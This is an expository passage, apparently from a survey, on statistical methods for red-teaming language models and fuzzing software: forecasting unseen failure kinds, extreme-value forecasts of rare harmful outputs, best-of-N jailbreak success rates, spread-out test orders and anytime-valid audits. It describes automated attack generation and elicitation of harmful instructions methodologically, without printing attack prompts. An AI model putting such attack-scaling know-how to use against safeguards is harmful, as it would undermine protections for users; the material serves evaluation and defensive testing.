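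Correcting the winner's score doesn't show that the right candidate won. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) compares two simulated models with success rates of 50.0% and 50.5%, each tested on 500 tasks. A correction reduces the inflation in their scores, but the models remain hard to rank because the standard error of the difference is 3.2 percentage points. Each model would need about 80,000 tasks before the half-point gap reached two standard errors. A red team that wants to name the most dangerous of several similar attacks faces the same difficulty.

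## Forecasts of what a longer campaign would have found

When a campaign loses its funding or access after 1,000 tests, the developer will want to know what another 1,000 would have found. Testers can forecast this by counting the kinds of failure that appeared only once, since a large number of these suggests that other kinds haven't been found yet. They can also measure how close each prompt came to causing a failure, and extrapolate from the closest ones to prompts they haven't sent.

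### Kinds that have appeared once

A tester might sort failures into kinds such as insults, leaked addresses and dangerous advice about medicines. If five kinds have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 tests, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test reveals a new kind of failure is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on this problem while trying to break German Enigma ciphers, according to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011).

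The last test of a campaign revealed a new kind if no earlier test had shown that kind, so the kind appears exactly once in the record. If the tests are independent random draws, each was equally likely to come last. The chance that the last test revealed a new kind is therefore the share of tests that show a kind seen only once, called a *singleton*.

In symbols, let pᵢ be the chance that a random test shows kind i. That kind is still missing after n tests with probability (1 − pᵢ)^n, so the expected chance that the next test reveals a new kind is

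Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n.

In n + 1 tests, kind i appears exactly once with probability (n + 1) · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n, because its one appearance can fall on any of the n + 1 tests. Adding these probabilities up over all kinds and dividing by n + 1 gives the same sum, Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n. *Forking* (2026) states the result as an exact identity between expected values. A tester who has run only n tests has to use the singletons from those n tests instead, which makes little difference when n is large.

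The estimate covers only new kinds of failure. If 200 of the 1,000 tests failed, but all except five of those failures were of kinds seen more than once, the next test has about a 20% chance of failing and a 0.5% chance of revealing a new kind of failure.

Only five kinds have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is rough. If each kind is rare, the typical error is about √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds that have appeared once and twice, and n is the number of tests. With f₁ = 5, f₂ = 3 and n = 1,000, this is 0.33 percentage points. Guarantees that hold for any mixture of kinds are much weaker. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a limit of e^(−ε²n) on the chance that the true probability of a new kind exceeds its expected value by ε or more. For 1,000 tests and a 5% chance, ε is 5.5 percentage points, eleven times the estimate of 0.5%.

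### Residual risk in software testing

Ecologists use similar methods to estimate how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies them to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds generated inputs to another program to make it crash. The "species" can be the different paths that inputs take through the code.

In Böhme's main example, the fuzzer AFL tested an image-processing library for a week. After 12 hours, 447 paths had appeared exactly once in 63.6 million inputs, so the estimated chance of a new path was 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million. AFL displays the time since the last new path, which was about 18 minutes at 12 hours and 31 seconds at 24 hours. A tester relying on that display would have concluded that discoveries were speeding up.

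A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the number of kinds still missing as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. After 12 hours, 447 paths had appeared once and 70 twice, so the formula gives 447²/140, or about 1,430 missing paths beyond the 4,944 that AFL had found. By the end of the week, AFL had run almost a billion inputs and found only 448 more paths, and the formula then gave an estimate of 16 still missing. The 12-hour estimate was therefore about three times too high, although Chao derived the formula as a lower bound.

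The library never crashed. Böhme argues that in such a case the Good–Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the *residual risk*, the chance that the next input reveals an error. Here a kind is a path together with whether the program crashed. If no input has caused a crash, every kind that involves a crash is still unseen, so the chance of a crash can't be greater than the chance of a new kind.

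This is correct for the true chance of a new kind, but the tester has only an estimate, which can be too low when no error has appeared. A chatbot that gives the same stock refusal 99.9% of the time and a dangerous answer otherwise has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests. If it passes, the record contains the same kind of response 1,000 times and no singletons, so the estimated risk is zero instead of 0.1%.

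In other cases the Good–Turing estimate is needlessly high. For independent random tests, the zero-failure bound of about 3/n is lower whenever more than three kinds of behaviour have appeared exactly once. After 12 hours of Böhme's campaign, the bound would have been about 150 times lower than the estimate if AFL had drawn its inputs independently. Good–Turing is more useful for showing whether a campaign is still finding new behaviour, and for campaigns that have already found failures.

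### What counts as a kind of failure

Software tools can automatically record the path each input takes, and Böhme requires that the same input always belong to the same kind. But a language model may respond differently each time to the same prompt, and its responses don't mark where one kind of failure ends and another begins. The tester has to decide how to group failures into kinds, and the table shows how the forecast could change with that decision for a campaign with 40 failures in 1,000 tests.

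| How the tester sorts the 40 failures | Kinds that appear once | Estimated chance of a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| Every different wording is its own kind | 40 | 4% |
| By rule broken and subject, with each medicine separate | 5 | 0.5% |
| By rule broken | 2 | 0.2% |
| All failures are one kind | 0 | 0% |

Merging kinds of failure can only lower the estimate, and splitting them has the opposite effect. The four figures estimate the chances of different events, so none of them is wrong. The first is the chance of a failure with new wording, which here equals the failure rate. A developer who chooses the categories after seeing the results can get almost any figure between zero and the failure rate, so the tester should define them beforehand. Two failures can sensibly be counted as the same kind if the same repair would fix both, although the tester may not know this until someone tries the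 repair.

Labelling errors can also inflate the estimate, which rises by 0.5 percentage points if a judge mistakenly gives five of the 40 failures labels that no other failure has.

A long conversation can also contain several kinds of failure at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary program that has a long, rarely used branch. When the 100th run enters it, the number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021. The Good–Turing estimate divides this by the 100 runs and gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one singleton. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On real programs, this method had a median error one-fifth that of Good–Turing. A tester who waited for the Good–Turing estimate to fall below a set risk would have wasted seven times as much testing time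 as one who used the new method.

### When the search adapts

Good–Turing also assumes that the chance of finding each kind stays the same throughout the campaign. AFL violates this assumption because it keeps the inputs that reach new code and makes variations of them. In a 2018 study, Böhme ran ten 100-hour campaigns on each of six programs and reported that the estimators still became more accurate as testing went on.

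A later study, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021), found that estimators designed for unchanging random inputs systematically and substantially underestimate the risk in adaptive campaigns, because the chance of finding a particular error rises during the campaign. If an engineer stops when the estimated risk reaches an acceptable level, the campaign might need to be orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to reach that level.

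The same can happen with prompts. If a failure requires two unusual features, and each appears in about one in a thousand random prompts, a random search finds the combination about once in a million tests. A tester who notices that prompts with the first feature get odd responses, and then varies only those prompts, needs about a thousand tests. The singletons found before that discovery can't be used to predict this jump in the rate of finding failures.

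Böhme's example contains such a jump. After ten minutes, inputs had reached 70.5% of the library's code statements. The forecast for 15 minutes was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%, a gap Böhme attributes to adaptive sampling. Eight of the eleven forecasts came within one percentage point of the actual figure.

Liyanage, Lee and colleagues note in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) that the bias can go in either direction. They shuffle the order of tests within short stretches of an adaptive campaign, during which the search changes little. They then estimate the rate of discovery for each stretch and extend the trend with a straight line on logarithmic scales. For four of five programs, the error was at most a tenth of that from a standard ecological method. The straight-line trend was observed in software, so a red team would have to check whether its own discoveries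 follow one.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

Counting kinds of failure helps little when every test has passed, but some of those passes may have been lucky. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A single test will almost certainly pass whether the prompt elicits the behaviour once in 10,000 responses or once in a billion, but the first rate is a much stronger warning.

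The aim is to forecast the highest elicitation probability among many more prompts than the tester has tried. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, says that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for the score ψ = −ln(−ln p), where p is the elicitation probability. For high scores, this means that

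ln(share of prompts with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. The most dangerous 1/n of prompts are those above the score at which the left side equals −ln n. Solving for p at that point gives

−ln p = C · n^(−k),

where k = −1/a and C is a constant. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Jones and colleagues estimate a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores.

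In the made-up example below, the tester has measured the first two rows and forecasts the others. The factor is 9/12, or 0.75.

| Number of prompts | −ln p | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.012% |
| 10,000 | 6.75 | 0.12% |
| 100,000 | 5.06 | 0.63% |

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. In most experiments, they calculated the probability that the target model would produce one specific harmful text, which takes much less compute than sampling responses. They used evaluation sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, for two Claude models and their base versions.

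The extreme-value forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was wrong by a factor of about 250. The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. The extreme-value forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

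Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given probability were better, with an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response in a whole deployment. This chance can be high even if each prompt is unlikely to elicit one. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-50,000 chance of eliciting the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 86%.

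In a smaller experiment that was closer to an ordinary campaign, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Their forecasts of the worst query's probability of producing the keyword were off by 17 percentage points on average, and correctly predicted whether it would exceed one half 75% of the time. But sampling 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts would take 100,000 tests, and that would still be too few per prompt to distinguish a probability of one in 10,000 from one in a billion.

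Testers can also use these forecasts to choose between two models that write test queries, one cheap and one expensive but better. For the same money, Jones and colleagues could generate 10 to 100 times as many queries with the cheap one. Across 223 combinations of budget, price and evaluation size, choosing by forecast identified the generator that would find the more dangerous query 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two true results differed by more than a factor of 100. A wrong choice matters most in these cases, but a tester can't know beforehand whether a decision is one of them.

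In all these experiments, the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same source, and the deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation sets. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they did not test it at that scale or with deployment queries of a different kind from the evaluation queries. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) applies the same branch of statistics to software testing. It estimates the risk that further fuzzing would reveal a larger difference in a program's behaviour than any seen so far.

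### Many attempts at the same request

An attacker's success over many attempts depends on how the chance of failure varies between requests, as the earlier example of two targets with the same failure rate showed. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates this variation from a limited number of attempts and uses it to forecast the results of many more.

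If an attack succeeds with probability θ on each attempt at a request, the target withstands N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Feng and colleagues assume that θ varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its parameter α determines how many requests have a θ close to zero. After many attempts, the target has withstood mainly those requests for which θ is below about 1/N, and their share shrinks like N^(−α). So if the attack has failed on a share R of the requests after n attempts each, the forecast share after N attempts is

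R · (n/N)^α.

For example, if α is 0.4 and 40% of requests have withstood 100 attempts, about 16% should withstand 1,000. The attack's success rate then rises from 60% to 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested three attack methods on two models with two judges, using 159 harmful requests. From 100 attempts per request, they forecast the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The usual method, which treats the observed success rate for each request as its true θ, had an error of 12.04 points, because it gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts a θ of zero and so predicts that it will never succeed. The new forecasts were also too low in nine of the twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, and their largest error was six points.

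The number of attempts can change which attack looks more dangerous. Against one of the models, one attack method was less successful than another on a single attempt but more successful when each had 15 attempts.

The forecast needs fewer responses than running 1,000 attempts per request, but it still needs 15,900. Feng and colleagues caution that α describes only the chosen requests and the particular attack, target and judge. The Beta distribution implies that every request will eventually succeed. If the target always refuses 30% of them, the success rate can never exceed 70%, but the forecast will keep rising towards 100%. A hundred failed attempts at a request don't show that the target will always refuse it, since a request with a θ of 0.1% has a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

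### Stopping when the expected yield is low

A tester with no fixed budget could use either kind of forecast to decide when to stop, for example when the expected number of new kinds of failure in the next 1,000 tests falls below one. The simplest version multiplies the Good–Turing estimate by 1,000. If five kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 tests, the expected number is five, so the campaign continues.

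That figure is too high if discoveries slow down as the missing kinds run out. Böhme gives a formula from ecology that allows for this. If f₀ is the estimated number of missing kinds, the expected number of new ones in m more tests is

f₀ · [1 − (1 − f₁/(n · f₀ + f₁))^m].

With five kinds seen once and three seen twice, Chao's formula gives an f₀ of about 4.2, and the next 1,000 tests should reveal 2.9 new kinds. Ecologists usually advise against forecasting further ahead than the number of tests already run.

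For the extreme-value method, the yield could be the number of prompts with an elicitation probability above 1%. In the example with a factor of 0.75, about one prompt in 213,000 exceeds that threshold, so the next 1,000 prompts have roughly a 1-in-200 chance of including one. In either version, the limit should depend on how serious the failures are, because a count of kinds gives a rude reply and a dangerous instruction the same weight.

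Neither forecast covers prompts that the test generator can't produce. If the generator writes only in standard English, the expected yield can fall to almost nothing while a dialect on which the target often fails remains untested. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues make the same point in *Reachable Coverage* about fuzzers, which can't find bugs in code that their inputs never reach. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes three open-source projects in which critical bugs survived years of automated testing. In one, the widely used media framework GStreamer, a security researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in 2024. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) accordingly limits its claims about residual risk to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's.

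Changing the generator can make an old forecast useless. Suppose a tester has run 9,000 tests with one generator, which no longer produces any singletons, and 100 with a new one, which has produced five. If the tester pools the records, the estimated chance that the next test finds a new kind is about 0.05%, so the tester would stop. For the new generator alone, the estimate is 5%. The method in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* avoids this mistake by making a separate estimate for each source of tests.

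Correlated tests can produce fewer singletons, which makes the Good–Turing estimate too low. If a tester writes 25 paraphrases of each of 40 templates, a template that exposes a new weakness will probably do so several times. Five templates might each reveal a kind of failure that no other template does, yet the 1,000 tests would contain no singletons and the estimate would be zero. Counting by template gives 5/40, an estimated 12.5% chance that the next template reveals something new. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* reports that Good–Turing similarly underestimated the probability of unseen word sequences. This is probably because words cluster in real text, so fewer sequences appear exactly once than if words occurred independently.

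Checking the forecast repeatedly creates another problem, because the tester will tend to stop when chance has made it low. For example, a target that fails on 0.5% of tests, each time in a new way, always has a true yield of five new kinds of failure per 1,000 tests. A tester who checks once, after 2,000 tests, has a 0.05% chance of seeing a forecast below one per 1,000. Checking after every test from the 500th onwards raises the chance of seeing such a forecast at some point to almost 10%.

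A tester can guard against this by confirming the forecast with new tests. Once the forecast falls below the limit, the tester freezes the list of known kinds and draws more random tests from the same source, recording only whether each one shows a kind that isn't on the list. The probability of seeing an unlisted kind is the same for every test, so the betting methods described earlier give a bound that remains valid however often the tester checks the results. But confirmation takes many tests. Even when the number is fixed in advance, the tester needs about 3,000 tests with no unlisted kind to show with 95% confidence that the yield is below one per 1,000.

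## Experiments on spreading tests out

Software engineers have compared spread-out tests with random ones for more than twenty years. Ordinary programs are easier to study than language models because a test often takes a fraction of a second and the output is either correct or not.

### Adaptive random testing

Chen, Leung and Mak (2004), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, proposed a simple way to spread out the inputs to a program. The first input is random. For each later test, the tester:

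1. draws ten candidate inputs at random,
2. measures each candidate's distance to the nearest input already run, and
3. runs the candidate for which this distance is largest.

This method is similar to farthest-first ordering but takes less computation because it doesn't consider every prompt in the pool. Chen and colleagues tried between 2 and 100 candidates and found little improvement beyond ten.

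The method relies on failures being clustered. Suppose a program should check whether x + y is greater than 4, but the programmer typed 3. If x and y each range from 0 to 10, the program fails only in a narrow diagonal strip, where the sum is above 3 but no more than 4. After the input (2.2, 2.2) has passed, the nearby input (2.1, 2.1) will probably pass too, so the tester should look further away. The same reasoning applies when the failures form a compact block. If they are isolated points scattered over the whole range, a pass gives almost no information about nearby inputs, and spreading the tests out doesn't help.

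Chen and colleagues inserted three to nine errors into each of 12 published numerical programs, which then failed on 0.03% to 0.18% of inputs. They ran both methods 3,000 times on each program and counted the tests up to the first failure. The table shows seven of the programs.

| Program | Random tests to first failure | Spread-out tests to first failure | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| el2 | 1,431 | 686 | 52% |
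| cel | 3,065 | 1,608 | 48% |
| airy | 1,381 | 799 | 42% |
| plgndr | 2,742 | 1,807 | 34% |
| gammq | 1,220 | 1,081 | 11% |
| golden | 1,861 | 1,830 | 2% |
| sncndn | 636 | 629 | 1% |

The saving was at least 34% for nine of the twelve programs, but within the margin of error for golden and sncndn. Chen and colleagues did not report the shape of each program's failure region, so the experiment doesn't show directly that clustering explains the differences.

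### Why the saving is limited to about half

A tester who has no idea where the failures are can't expect to save much more than half of the tests. If the failure region is equally likely to be anywhere, every test has the same chance p of hitting it, wherever the tester puts it. The chance that n tests include at least one failure is then at most n · p. The expected number of tests up to the first failure is the sum, over n = 0, 1, 2, ..., of the chance that the first n tests all pass, so it is at least

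Σ max(0, 1 − n · p) ≈ 1/(2p) + 1/2.

Random draws take 1/p tests on average to find a failure. For a failure rate of 1%, that is 100 tests, compared with at least 50.5 for any other method. Random tests can check the same possible failure locations more than once, and spreading tests out helps only by removing this overlap.

The 52% saving for el2 is slightly above the limit. This can happen because the limit is an average over all possible failure locations, and the failures in a particular program are in a fixed place. Adaptive random testing tends to run many tests near the edges of the range, where points are far from the others, so it may have done especially well on el2 because the failures were near an edge.

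When tests come from a pool of prompts, spreading them out saves tests partly because no prompt is repeated. If one prompt in a pool of 1,000 always fails and the rest never do, random draws with repeats take 1,000 tests on average to find it, while a random order without repeats takes 500.5. No other order can do better without some clue about which prompt fails. A fair comparison should therefore use a random order without repeats as the baseline.

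### The dispute over cost

Counting tests ignores the time it takes to choose them. Adaptive random testing compares ten candidates with every earlier input before each test, so the total number of distance calculations grows with the square of the number of tests. The 686 tests for el2 require about 2.4 million distance calculations. If the program runs in microseconds, a tester could run many more random tests in the same time.

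Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, argued that the whole literature on the method relied on simulations or on case studies with unreasonably high failure rates. They made small, systematic changes to the code of 11 programs to produce 3,727 faulty versions. To study the shapes of failure regions, they used 780 versions whose faults were harder to detect. They also noted that ARTOO, an extension of the method to object-oriented programs, usually needed fewer tests than random testing to find a fault, but took 1.6 times as long on average because of the distance calculations.

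Meyer (2011), in *Testing insights*, replied on behalf of the group that developed ARTOO. He pointed out that their paper had reported the extra time prominently, but he accepted that the number of tests to the first fault is not a very useful measure. He had already argued in 2008 that testers should judge a method by the number of faults it finds as a function of time.

Meyer rejected the claim about simulations and failure rates because his group had tested real, delivered software. He also distrusted results from inserted faults, which in his experience resemble typing mistakes, while the important faults come from errors in a programmer's reasoning. He knew of no good studies on the question, however. His objection also applies to the favourable results from 2004, because Chen and colleagues used inserted faults too.

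Researchers were slow to change what they measured. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) covers 131 empirical studies, of which 73% counted the tests needed to reach the first failure and only about 8% measured the time. More recent work tries to speed up test selection. *VPP-ART* (2021) organises the earlier inputs so that the nearest one is quicker to find, and *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) uses an approximate search for the nearest input.

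If spreading tests out reduces the number needed by 40%, it saves time overall as long as choosing a test takes less than two-thirds as long as running and judging one. Red teams can easily meet this condition. A person may need minutes to judge a response, while a computer can compare a new prompt's embedding with those of 10,000 others in milliseconds. The time needed to choose tests is therefore a weak objection to using the method in red teaming, but the method still depends on failing prompts being close together in the embedding space.

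### Quasi-random testing and a car detector

Quasi-random testing avoids distance calculations by taking inputs from a ready-made sequence, such as the Halton or Sobol sequence. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, used the Halton sequence to look for mistakes by squeezeDet, a neural network that locates cars in pictures of roads. Their image generator had 14 adjustable features, including the background, the cars' positions and the brightness. They counted an image as a failure if the network missed too many cars or marked too many that weren't there.

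| Way of choosing images | Failures in 10,000 images | Average time to find a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 103 | 30 seconds |
| Random, with a minimum distance between failures | 96 | 55 seconds |
| Halton's order | 287 | 92 seconds |

Even coverage can't explain why Halton's order found almost three times as many failures as random draws. Over 10,000 images, the two methods should find about the same number, because both estimate the same overall failure rate. Spreading tests out should make the first failure come earlier and the failures more varied. Halton's order may have covered the 14 features unevenly, since its coverage is known to get worse as features are added, or the runs may have differed in some other way.

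The times are also hard to reconcile with the counts. Dreossi and colleagues explain that more diverse failures take more iterations to find, but testing in Halton's order found more failures in the same number of iterations.

They also retrained the network on the failures they had found and tested it on five sets of difficult images. Precision, the share of the network's detections that were correct, rose by 16.1 percentage points on average with failures from Halton's order and by 14.4 points with failures from random images. Recall, the share of cars it detected, rose by 14.6 points in both cases. The failures from Halton's order may therefore have been somewhat more varied, but the difference is small.

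### Spreading out a model's responses

The closest experiment with language models spreads out the responses to a single prompt instead of the prompts themselves. In *QuasiMoTTo*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to solve puzzles in fewer attempts. A model that makes many independent attempts at a puzzle often repeats the same answer.

They built on *Arithmetic Sampling* (Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues, 2023), which turns a number between 0 and 1 into a response. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose the first token is "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4. Numbers below 0.6 then lead to "Yes" and the rest to "No". The method divides each of these intervals in the same way for the second token, and so on. Every possible response gets an interval as wide as its probability,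 so a uniformly random number produces an ordinary sample from the model. Responses that begin alike lie next to each other, so numbers that are far apart tend to give different responses.

For k attempts, the most successful version of QuasiMoTTo uses the numbers

(i − 1)/k + Δ, for i = 1, ..., k,

where Δ is a random shift of the kind described earlier. Each number is uniformly random on its own, so the chance that any single attempt succeeds stays the same. Only the chance of at least one success changes. Li and colleagues show that this chance can't exceed k · p, or 1 if that is smaller, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With p = 1% and k = 100, independent attempts have a 63% chance and the limit is 100%. The same inequality limits the saving in software testing to about half.

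Li and colleagues tested the method on arithmetic puzzles, mazes, sudokus and grid patterns, using small models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. Sampling with evenly spaced numbers matched the success rate of independent sampling with 25% to 47% fewer attempts, and came close to the theoretical limit. The answers were short and easy to check. Li and colleagues note that for longer reasoning, one would first have to define when two solutions count as the same.

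Like other fixed-size designs, the evenly spaced version requires the tester to know k in advance. With a shift of 0.1, the numbers are 0.1, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.85 for four attempts and 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for five, so only the first number is the same.

The four numbers can, however, be doubled to a complete set of eight by including 0.225, 0.475, 0.725 and 0.975. Li and colleagues do the reverse, taking every second number from a long run to estimate how well a shorter run would have done. A tester with no fixed budget could therefore add a random shift to van der Corput's order to get a complete, evenly spaced set after 1, 2, 4, 8 attempts and so on.

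Another version of QuasiMoTTo uses a Sobol' sequence, with one coordinate for each token position. The tester can extend a run with this version, ideally to the next power of two. It also needed fewer attempts than independent sampling, but the reduction was smaller than with the evenly spaced numbers. Li and colleagues' explanation is that it spreads out the choices at each token position rather than whole responses. Their method of estimating results for shorter runs works only for powers of two, so it doesn't show what happens when a run ends at any other length.

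A red team could use this technique to find out whether a target ever fails on a particular prompt. If the failing responses all begin with agreement and the safe ones with a refusal, the failures may form a single interval. Evenly spaced numbers are certain to hit that interval if the gaps between them are narrower than the interval. If the dangerous content appears late in many differently worded responses, the failures will be scattered over many tiny intervals, and spreading may not help. Outside testers may be unable to use the technique on a commercial model, because they would need to control how it picks each token.

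They could still use it to write the test prompts with a model of their own. Each prompt would be an ordinary draw from that model, so for a fixed number of tests the average result would remain an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. Li and colleagues did not test either use.

### Topic coverage with a limited number of queries

Automated attackers often find one weakness and keep exploiting it. Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report in *RedTopic* that, against OpenAI's GPT-4o, one earlier method produced prompts mostly about hackers and another mostly about assassins. They trained a small language model to write attack prompts, rewarding it both for successful attacks and for covering different topics. They measured how much two topics differ by comparing embeddings from a model that developers use to detect harmful content.

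Their main score is the sum of the topic diversity of all successful attacks, divided by the total number of attempts and multiplied by 100. An attacker needs both frequent successes and varied topics to score well, as the results for GPT-4o show.

| Method | Attack success rate | Average topic diversity of successes | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM, which rewards varied wording | 82.7% | 0.011 | 0.88 |
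| ASTRAL, which uses a list of harmful topics | 6.6% | 0.137 | 2.06 |
| RedTopic | 23.6% | 0.139 | 3.23 |

Across seven targets, RedTopic's combined score was 5% to 66% higher than the next best method's. Ding and colleagues also added the reward for topic diversity to two earlier methods, which isolates the reward's effect better. The combined scores rose from 1.35 to 2.31 and from 0.88 to 1.88, but the attack success rates fell from about 80% to about 50%, so the reward would seem to make both methods worse if only successful attacks were counted.

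The score somewhat favours RedTopic, because its training rewarded the same measure of diversity. As a separate check, Ding and colleagues sorted the successful attacks into standard categories of harm. RedTopic's attacks were spread more evenly across these categories than those of the other methods that work without a list of topics.

Ding and colleagues describe the combined score as the vulnerabilities found within 100 interactions, but they calculated it from 10,240 attempts and scaled it to 100. The order of the attempts doesn't affect the score, so an attacker that spent its first 5,000 attempts on the topic of hackers would score the same as one that made the same attempts but mixed the topics from the start. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding diversity produces more varied attacks over a long run, but not how many topics a campaign would cover if it ended after 100 tests.

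Research on choosing training data gives a reason to be cautious about diverse subsets in general. In *ICLHerd*, Wen and Mou (2026) used herding to choose language model training data from a pool of 5.8 million examples. They report that it beat existing selection methods, but that random selection was a strong competitor. Training a model is a different task from finding its failures, but a red team shouldn't assume that a designed order will easily beat a random one.

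### The missing trial

No published trial seems to have tested whether a list of prompts that is well spread at every prefix finds failures sooner in a red-teaming campaign against a language model. The software experiments tested this kind of ordering, but not on language models. QuasiMoTTo spreads out responses rather than prompts, and RedTopic changes which prompts the attacker writes, not the order in which a tester sends them.

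A direct trial would compare several orders of the same pool, using the same judge. The cheapest way is to run the whole pool once and replay the results:

1. Send every prompt in the pool to the target, judge every response and save the results.
2. Sort the failures into kinds, using definitions written beforehand.
3. Go through the saved results in each order, such as random without repeats, rotation through topics, farthest-first and herding.
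4. At every prefix length, record the number of failures, the number of kinds found and the error in the estimated failure rate.

A pool of 5,000 prompts takes 5,000 tests, however many orders the researchers compare. For the random order, they can even calculate the average result exactly. If m of the N prompts in the pool show a particular kind of failure, the chance that it appears within the first n tests is

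1 − C(N − m, n)/C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A kind that ten prompts in a pool of 1,000 reveal has a 65% chance of appearing in the first 100 tests. A spread-out order is better at that point if it finds more than 65% of such kinds.

The trial has to report results at every prefix length because the usual measures from software testing don't suit open-ended campaigns. *VPP-ART* recommends measuring the chance of at least one failure when the number of tests is fixed, and the number of tests to the first failure when testing stops at that failure. An open-ended campaign has no fixed number of tests and usually continues after a failure. The total number of failures isn't enough either, because 50 failures may all come from one weakness.

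Comparing a few live campaigns would reveal little, because the number of tests to the first failure varies greatly from run to run. Chen and colleagues needed about 1,500 runs per program to measure the average number to within 5%. By the same formula, measuring it to within 20% would take about 100 runs. Replaying saved results makes that many runs practical, but the results for one pool and one target may be unusual. Researchers should therefore use several targets and repeat the comparison on random parts of the pool.

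They should also compare the orders over the same total time, as the dispute over adaptive random testing showed. That total includes computing embeddings and distances, but judging will usually take the most time. The odd prompts that farthest-first ordering picks early may take a person longer to judge. If the judge is automatic, people should check a sample of the recorded failures and passes from each part of the list.

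Before running the full pool, researchers could test a few hundred pairs of neighbouring prompts to check that prompts with similar embeddings produce similar results.

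## Experiments on audits that may stop at any time

Zhou and colleagues studied what a tester can conclude from an audit after choosing each test in light of earlier results and stopping at will. Tests chosen this way can't support claims about average performance, so the team looked for other claims that they can support. The team built e-processes (the running scores of evidence described earlier) for two such claims and tried them on science questions, clinical notes and pictures of birds.

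### Two competing hypotheses

Zhou and colleagues define a failure mode as any group that makes up at least a share ε of all inputs and on which the target's average score is below a threshold q. In their experiments, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, ε is 5%, and q is usually 0.85. With these values, the target fails more than 15% of the time on the inputs in a failure mode.

The *model's hypothesis* is that the target has no failure mode. An auditor (the person or program that chooses the tests) who rejects it has found evidence of one. The *auditor's hypothesis* is that the auditor's strategy chooses only failure modes from test m onward. If the results refute this hypothesis, the target has passed the audit.

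The two hypotheses can't both be true, because no strategy can settle on a failure mode that doesn't exist. The auditor can therefore wrongly reject at most one of them, so each can have the full 5% error allowance. The audit ends when the evidence against either one reaches 20. But both hypotheses are false if a failure mode exists and the auditor doesn't find it. The target may then pass, and the pass is formally correct because the auditor's strategy didn't settle on a failure mode.

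### The likelihood-ratio score

Before each test, the auditor names a group and draws an input from it at random. If there is no failure mode, the target has at least an 85% chance of answering correctly, whichever group the auditor names. Suppose the auditor bets that the chance is only 60%. A failure multiplies the evidence by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67, and a pass multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. As with the earlier bets, these multipliers average at most 1 if there is no failure mode, so the auditor can't expect the evidence to grow in that case.

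Three failures in a row raise the evidence to 19, just short of the threshold, and a fourth raises it to 51. Each pass cancels about a third of the gain from a failure. If the auditor draws from a group on which the target is 60% accurate, the auditor needs about 19 tests on average to reject the model's hypothesis.

The auditor can switch to another group after any test and keep the evidence gathered so far. A single running score needs a threshold of only 20, whereas separate scores for 28 groups would each need a threshold of 28 · 20 = 560 for the same overall error rate. However, a rejection based on the single score is evidence only that at least one of the groups chosen was a failure mode. It doesn't identify the group or estimate its failure rate.

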